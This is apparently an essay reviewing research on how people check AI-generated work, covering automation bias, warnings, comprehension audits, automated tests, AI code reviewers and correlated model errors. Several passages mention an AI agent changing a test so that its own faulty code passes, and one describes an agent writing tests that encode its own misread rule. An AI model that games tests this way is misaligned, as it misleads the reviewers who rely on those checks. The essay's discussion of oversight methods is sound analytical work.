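Making people explain or justify their decisions is cheaper than redesigning their software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite an experiment by Mosier and colleagues (1996). As they describe it, people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. But telling reviewers they are accountable may not make them feel accountable, and conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more regardless of that feeling.

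How people review also depends on what they have to answer for. A radiologist has a reason to agree with an AI if they expect a lawyer to use any disagreement with it against them, whereas having to say which checks they made gives a reviewer a reason to make some. For the billing function, a note such as "entered a $60 charge and a $60 refund, got 0" would take a few seconds to write, and a colleague could repeat the test. Ticking a box that says "I have reviewed this code" takes even less time, but someone who hasn't reviewed the code can do it just as easily.

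### Training

Training can change how people use AI, but the evidence that it helps them catch errors is mixed. The physicians in Qazi's first trial were still susceptible to wrong advice after a 20-hour course, but that trial had no untrained group for comparison.

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) compared students who had attended a workshop on AI with students who had not. Those who had attended were about 16 percentage points less likely to accept a suggested prompt for a science task. They were especially likely to turn down vague prompts, and they asked more follow-up questions when they did use them. All the students judged the AI's answers more accurately when the prompt was specific, and the workshop made this difference larger. This suggests that people trained to write better instructions may also find the answers easier to judge, but it doesn't show that they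 would spot an error in a finished document.

Practice on realistic faults may work better than general lessons. In an experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, programmers fixed more silent defects after seeing their first results. Buçinca and colleagues note that, in medicine, interventions at the moment of decision seem to improve diagnosis more than lessons beforehand.

### Warnings and explanations

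The easiest safeguard to add is an on-screen warning that the AI can make mistakes. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested this warning in a randomized trial in medical education and found that it failed. One likely reason is that the warning appears beside every answer, right or wrong, so it doesn't help readers decide which ones to check.

Stronger warnings can change people's opinions without protecting them. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment that tried to "inoculate" people by teaching them that AI is an unreliable source. Afterwards they trusted AI less in general, but its false claims influenced their reasoning as much as before. An employer who surveyed their trust in AI would conclude that the warning had worked. Similarly, labels on AI-written code may make reviewers look at it for longer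 without finding more faults.

*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews the research and concludes that explanations alone do not reduce overreliance and can even increase it. An explanation can help because it is about a particular answer. If an agent explained that it had left out refunds because it treated them as cancellations, the programmer could see the mistake immediately. But people often take the existence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't examine its content.

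Some designers leave out part of the AI's explanation so that readers have to work out the missing step themselves. Others have the AI explain why it chose one option over a plausible alternative. Ghosh and colleagues report that such designs have reduced overreliance, and that people sometimes learned more without becoming less accurate. They doubt that more text would help someone who already has a long draft to read.

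Most of this research is about decisions with a right answer, such as a diagnosis. *Framing an AI with Values* looked at writing instead, and found that people relied less on an AI that the researchers had framed with values. But people who rely less on an AI don't necessarily catch more of its mistakes. Someone who uses only half of a draft, without checking it, still misses every error in that half.

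### Warnings matched to expertise

In *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration* (2026), Yang and Ma propose a system that stores a profile of each user's strong and weak subjects and has the AI step in with warnings more often on the weak ones. They argue that people often don't notice when a task goes beyond what they can judge, because work in a field close to their own can still look familiar.

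They tested the system on four language models, but not on people. When the user profile described a language technology expert, the AI stepped in on 1 of 30 questions about computing and on all 30 about medicine and law. When it described a literature professor, the AI stepped in on all 30 computing questions. The models adjusted to the profile, but nobody knows whether users would catch more errors as a result. A profile can also be too broad. A Python expert who has never worked on billing might get no warning about the refund rule.

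### Comprehension audits

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose *comprehension audits*, which would test whether the people responsible for a piece of work understand it. They designed the audits for companies that develop advanced AI, where AI now writes most of the new code. An independent auditor would choose a finished experiment or a change to a system, study it, and then, at short notice, ask the people responsible to explain what it does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. Those people could use an AI to find and display their work, but not to answer the questions.

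At least one person on the team would need to understand each important part. If nobody did, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the team fixed the problem. Repeated failures would have more serious consequences for the unit, but would not count against anyone in a performance review. Auditors would look for evidence that people understood the work when they approved it, so that nobody could pass by studying just before the audit.

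Because auditors can't examine everything, the proposal relies on sampling. If a share f of all contributions would fail an audit, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

A company needs 17 audits to have a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a quarter of contributions would fail, and 90 audits if only 5 percent would. But finding one failure is weak evidence of how common failures are, because 17 audits have a 58 percent chance of finding at least one even when only 5 percent of contributions would fail. Bodkin and colleagues sensibly treat a failure as a reason to look more closely, but a company would need many more audits to tell whether understanding was getting better or worse.

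The audits would also take a lot of skilled time, because auditors would need to be as qualified as the people they question and to spend long enough inside the company to learn how its systems work. Bodkin and colleagues expect that the prospect of an audit would lead people to study AI-written work more carefully before approving it, but nobody has tested this.

A team can pass an audit and still approve an error, because its members may understand what the code does without knowing what it should do. A programmer could explain how the class function merges two back-to-back classes without realising that it should keep them separate. An auditor who asked only how the code works would pass that programmer. To find the fault, the auditor would have to ask what the gym wants to happen when one class ends at ten o'clock and the next begins.

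## Ways to reduce what people must check

Asking reviewers to look harder works only as long as they can keep paying attention. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed changes made by coding agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they commented on individual lines 22 percent less. Their approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell over that period. They may have learned which agents' changes were sound, but there are signs of less thorough review elsewhere too. Bodkin and colleagues found that in AI research projects on GitHub, people wrote fewer comments per thousand lines of code as automation increased.

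The alternative is to let software do the checks that need no judgement, and to spend human attention where it prevents the most harm.

### Checks that software can do alone

| Check | What a pass guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Look up every citation | The source exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| Compare quotations with their sources | The words appear in the source | Whether the context changes their meaning |
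| Compare two versions entry by entry | Nothing else changed | Whether the changes and the original are right |
| Run tests | The program gives the expected results in the tested cases | Other cases, and whether the expected results are right |
| Check a proof by machine | The stated property always holds | Whether it is the property people need |

Looking up citations would have caught most of the invented cases in Charlotin's database. But a failed search doesn't prove that a source is invented. Most of the suspicious references in the audit of computing education papers were false alarms. Someone therefore has to check the citations that a search doesn't find, which are far fewer than the total.

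A quotation can match its source exactly and still mislead, for example if a judge was describing an argument before rejecting it. Software that checks quotations against their sources also needs quotation marks to find them. The lawyer in *Leiske v. Kidd* removed the quotation marks but left the false descriptions of the cases, so software would have had nothing to compare.

Comparing versions works best when the software uses the document's structure. For the price list that an AI sorted, making an unreported change, a program that matches items by name would show one difference, leaving the reviewer one price to check.

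### Tests and proofs

Once someone has written a test with a $60 charge and a $60 refund, software can run it after every change to the billing function, which takes people almost no effort. But someone has to decide that the answer should be 0. If the agent that misread the refund rule also writes the test, it may put 60 as the expected answer.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) had five language models write programs for standard exercises, kept the faulty programs and asked the models for tests. Tests written without the faulty code caught 25 percent of the faults, while tests written after it caught 14 percent. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the problem. Both figures are low partly because the researchers chose faults that were hard to expose. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026)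 found that when models saw buggy code, only about 3 percent of the tests they wrote failed on that code and passed on the corrected version.

A team can get more from automatic tests by having the AI write them from the billing rules before any code exists. People still need to check the expected results, as *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) also concludes, but a list of expected totals is usually much shorter than the program. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani (2026) advises reading changes to tests more carefully than changes to code, because an agent may change a test so that its own faulty code passes.

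A machine-checked proof covers cases that nobody thought to test. For example, a programmer could state that, for every possible list of records, a billing function returns the total of approved charges minus refunds. If a proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof of this, it doesn't matter whether a person or an AI wrote the proof. But someone still has to read the statement, because if it left out refunds, a function that ignored them would satisfy it. Here the statement is one line. For a large program, working out what to prove can take longer than reading the code would have.

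### How many bugs AI reviewers find

An AI reviewer reads a code change and comments on possible faults. It can point out a case that no test covers, but its approval doesn't guarantee that the change is correct.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 changes to open-source programs, each containing a bug that people had found. The researchers did not tell the AI reviewers that there was a bug. In its top five comments, the best model, Claude Opus 5, identified 71.9 percent of the bugs, at about $3 per review. A model from about five months earlier had identified 47.7 percent. AI reviewers did worse on large changes and on bugs that could not be seen in the changed lines alone. On a company's private code, their performance dropped by up to 25.5 percent.

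Other benchmarks give lower figures. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) found that the strongest systems detected about a third of known defects. In *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026), AI tools found about 40 percent of the issues that human reviewers had raised. The three benchmarks use different material and scoring, so a team will learn more by testing an AI reviewer on the team's own past bugs.

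These percentages exclude false alarms. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) reports that AI reviewers of hardware designs rarely missed bugs but routinely rejected correct designs. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that projects adopted 16.6 percent of suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5 percent of those from people, though some of the suggestions they ignored may have been good.

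An AI reviewer can save work even if it raises many false alarms. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the AI flags 90 percent of the faulty ones and 20 percent of the sound ones. People who check only the flagged changes read 235 instead of 1,000. About one in five of the flagged changes is faulty, and 5 faulty changes go through unread.

AI audits also find mistakes in code that people wrote and approved long ago. In October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language that most websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws that researchers had found with OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Fixing flaws can take much longer than finding them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws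 found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, each of which gives someone more to check.

### Checks that miss the same errors

Suppose a draft contains 100 errors and each of two checks misses 20 of them. If the checks are independent, the second misses 20 percent of what the first missed, and 4 errors escape. If both fail on the same cases, all 20 escape. In general,

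share missed by both = first check's miss rate × second check's miss rate on the errors the first missed.

If the second check misses half of the errors that got past the first, 10 escape.

In the results from Yang and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 was more likely to miss a bug if human reviewers had missed it too. Reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the project accepted the change, and people found the other half later. The AI missed 20.4 percent of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 35.8 percent of those they had missed. Reviewers and the AI both missed the same 17.9 percent of bugs, compared with about 14 percent if their misses had been independent. Yang and colleagues chose the half-and-half mix, so these aren't miss rates for ordinary work. But the AI found nearly two-thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed, so it is still a useful second check.

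Two AI models may often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when the models came from different companies.

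Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated what such overlap does to a panel. If k models vote and the average correlation between their errors is φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes. For nine models with a correlation of 0.39, that is about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The models had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as correct, so some of the shared errors may be items on which people disagree too.

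There is less evidence about reviewing finished work. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by one model. Two reviews by that model found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model found 56.7 percent. Two reviews by the other company's model did almost as well as one by each, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song matched the reviewers' comments to the planted errors automatically and did not check the matches by hand.

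Osmani cites a more encouraging result. An engineer ran four AI review tools on 146 changes, and 93.4 percent of the places they flagged were flagged by only one tool. But this measures overlap in what the tools flagged, including false alarms, so four tools can flag entirely different lines and all miss the refund fault.

A second check is more likely to catch what the first missed if it is a different kind of check. Two models may both misread the refund rule and approve the faulty code, but a test with the right expected total will still fail. *RTLReviewBench* similarly suggests running a simulation when AI reviewers disagree. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for making a human-written specification the main barrier against errors, because AI reviewers share blind spots with the AI that wrote the code.

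### What people do after an AI has reviewed the work

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 professional developers. Those who started from an AI review concentrated on the places it had flagged. They found more minor issues than developers working without one, but did not find a greater number of serious issues.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Of those asked about using AI for review, 46 percent said that after relying on it, they worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient. Neither study tested what happens when an AI approves a faulty change without comment. The closest evidence is the mammography experiment in which readers found far fewer cancers when they used an AI that had failed to flag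 them.

If an AI review misses 20 of 100 errors, and relying on it raises a person's miss rate on those 20 from 20 to 60 percent, 12 errors escape instead of 4. That is still fewer than the 20 the person would miss working alone. The AI review becomes harmful if people rely on it so heavily that more errors escape than would have without it.

AI review can also create more work. Xu and colleagues studied open-source projects that adopted GitHub's AI reviewer in 2025. Human-written changes got through review faster, but the projects received more submissions, and changes from automated accounts took longer to review. Most of those accounts followed fixed rules and did not use language models, so a large number of changes from coding agents might have a different effect. Newman and colleagues found that developers who used AI for review had no less difficulty keeping up, though they may have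 started using it because they were already overwhelmed.

### Smaller and fewer changes

In the same survey, 47 percent of developers said the changes they reviewed were too large at least half the time. Smaller changes are easier to understand, and Yang and colleagues found that AI reviewers also catch more bugs in them.

Splitting a large change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and it can hide a fault in how the parts work together. Suppose one change removes refund handling from the billing function because a second change is supposed to subtract refunds later, but the second change never does. Each change looks reasonable on its own, so someone has to check them together.

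A team can cap the number of changes awaiting review. If agents propose 30 changes a day and the team can review 20 properly, the backlog grows by 10 a day unless people start skimming. With a cap, the team has to decide which changes are worth having, though this delays some useful fixes.

Teams can also refuse changes that aren't ready. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 59.5 percent of respondents said they wanted things like a human explanation of the change, a person who takes ownership of it and disclosure of AI use. When naming the two most helpful measures, developers in Newman's survey most often included review by the author before submission. These are reviewers' opinions, and nobody measured whether fewer faults got past review.

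### Review matched to stakes

Osmani recommends basing the amount of review on a change's "blast radius", or how much harm it could do. A change to a payment system might need tests, two AI reviewers and a person who knows the system, while a small settings change might need only an automatic check and a glance.

An invented example shows why this can be better than treating all changes alike. A reviewer has five hours to check 10 changes to billing and 90 to the wording of web pages. Each change has a 5 percent chance of containing a fault, which would cost $10,000 in billing and $100 on a web page. A one-minute review catches 10 percent of faults, a three-minute review 20 percent and a twenty-minute review 70 percent.

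| How the reviewer spends the time | Expected escaped faults | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes on every change | 4.0 | $4,360 |
| 20 minutes on each billing change, 1 on each of the others | 4.2 | $1,905 |

The second plan lets slightly more errors through but costs less than half as much. An employer who judged reviewers only by how many errors get through would choose the wrong plan.

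Whether a team can undo a mistake matters as well as what the mistake costs. A team can restore an old web page in a minute, but it can't unsend an email or recover deleted data that nobody copied. Somebody also has to notice a problem before the team can undo it. The business could easily replace the faulty billing function, but it might send wrong bills for months before anyone noticed.

Osmani has AI agents sort incoming changes by risk, then spends a few minutes confirming the ones they label safe and reads the dangerous ones carefully. The main risk is that an agent will misclassify a change. If it describes a change to a refund rule as tidying, Osmani will give that change only a quick check.

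Random audits can reveal such mistakes. A team could pick some low-risk changes at random each month and review them as carefully as the high-risk ones. If reviewers find no faults in 60 of these changes, the fault rate is probably below about 5 percent. If they catch only half of the faults, the limit is about 10 percent. Auditing a small sample prevents few errors directly, but it shows whether light review is safe enough to continue.

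### Does anyone need to read every line?

Software teams disagree about how far to take these methods. Newman and colleagues report that the company StrongDM tells its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans", while guidelines from the Debian software project require human review of every change.

*The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026) argues against requiring human review for most changes, because people can't keep up with coding agents and their approval becomes a formality that gives false assurance. Monperrus proposes that independent agents review routine changes while people focus on writing precise requirements and judging high-risk changes. Because agents can share blind spots, several AI reviewers would all have to agree before a change goes through.

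Kohli's results suggest that adding reviewers would help less than Monperrus hopes. Requiring every reviewer to approve a change also causes more false alarms. If five reviewers each independently reject 10 percent of sound changes, at least one will object to 41 percent of them. When the reviewers' errors overlap more, there are fewer false alarms, but the extra reviewers also catch fewer additional mistakes.

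Moving human effort to requirements would have prevented the refund fault if somebody had specified the correct total for a member with a refund. It works less well for behaviour that nobody thought to rule out. For example, if the billing function also copied members' card numbers into a log file, every test of the totals would still pass. A person or an AI reviewer reading the code might notice the extra line.

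Some people value reading code because it keeps them familiar with the program. One developer told Newman and colleagues that they were reluctant to automate code review because it was their "main mechanism for understanding what's happening in the product." In *Party of One for Code Review!*, a post sponsored by a company that sells AI review, Beck wants review to show whether the code is still easy enough for people and AI to change. Zhong and colleagues found that over 95 percent of AI reviewers' comments concerned improvements or defects, while people's comments also helped colleagues understand the code and share knowledge.

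Monperrus replies that agents can explain code whenever someone asks. But accurate explanations didn't help people judge AI-written assertions, and explanations that left something out made their judgments worse. Reading the code doesn't guarantee that someone understands it either. The developer who approved every line of a feature in an unfamiliar language is an example.

Osmani argues that people can stop reading every line but should still examine the parts where a mistake would be serious. He describes a developer working alone who ships about 40 changes a day and has largely stopped reviewing code. The developer writes detailed plans beforehand and has software check the results. Osmani warns that the same routine could go badly for a team with many users and a ten-year-old program, where someone under pressure may have to repair code that nobody on the team has read. A team could test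 how well it would cope by planting a fault in a test copy of its program and timing how long people take to repair it without AI.
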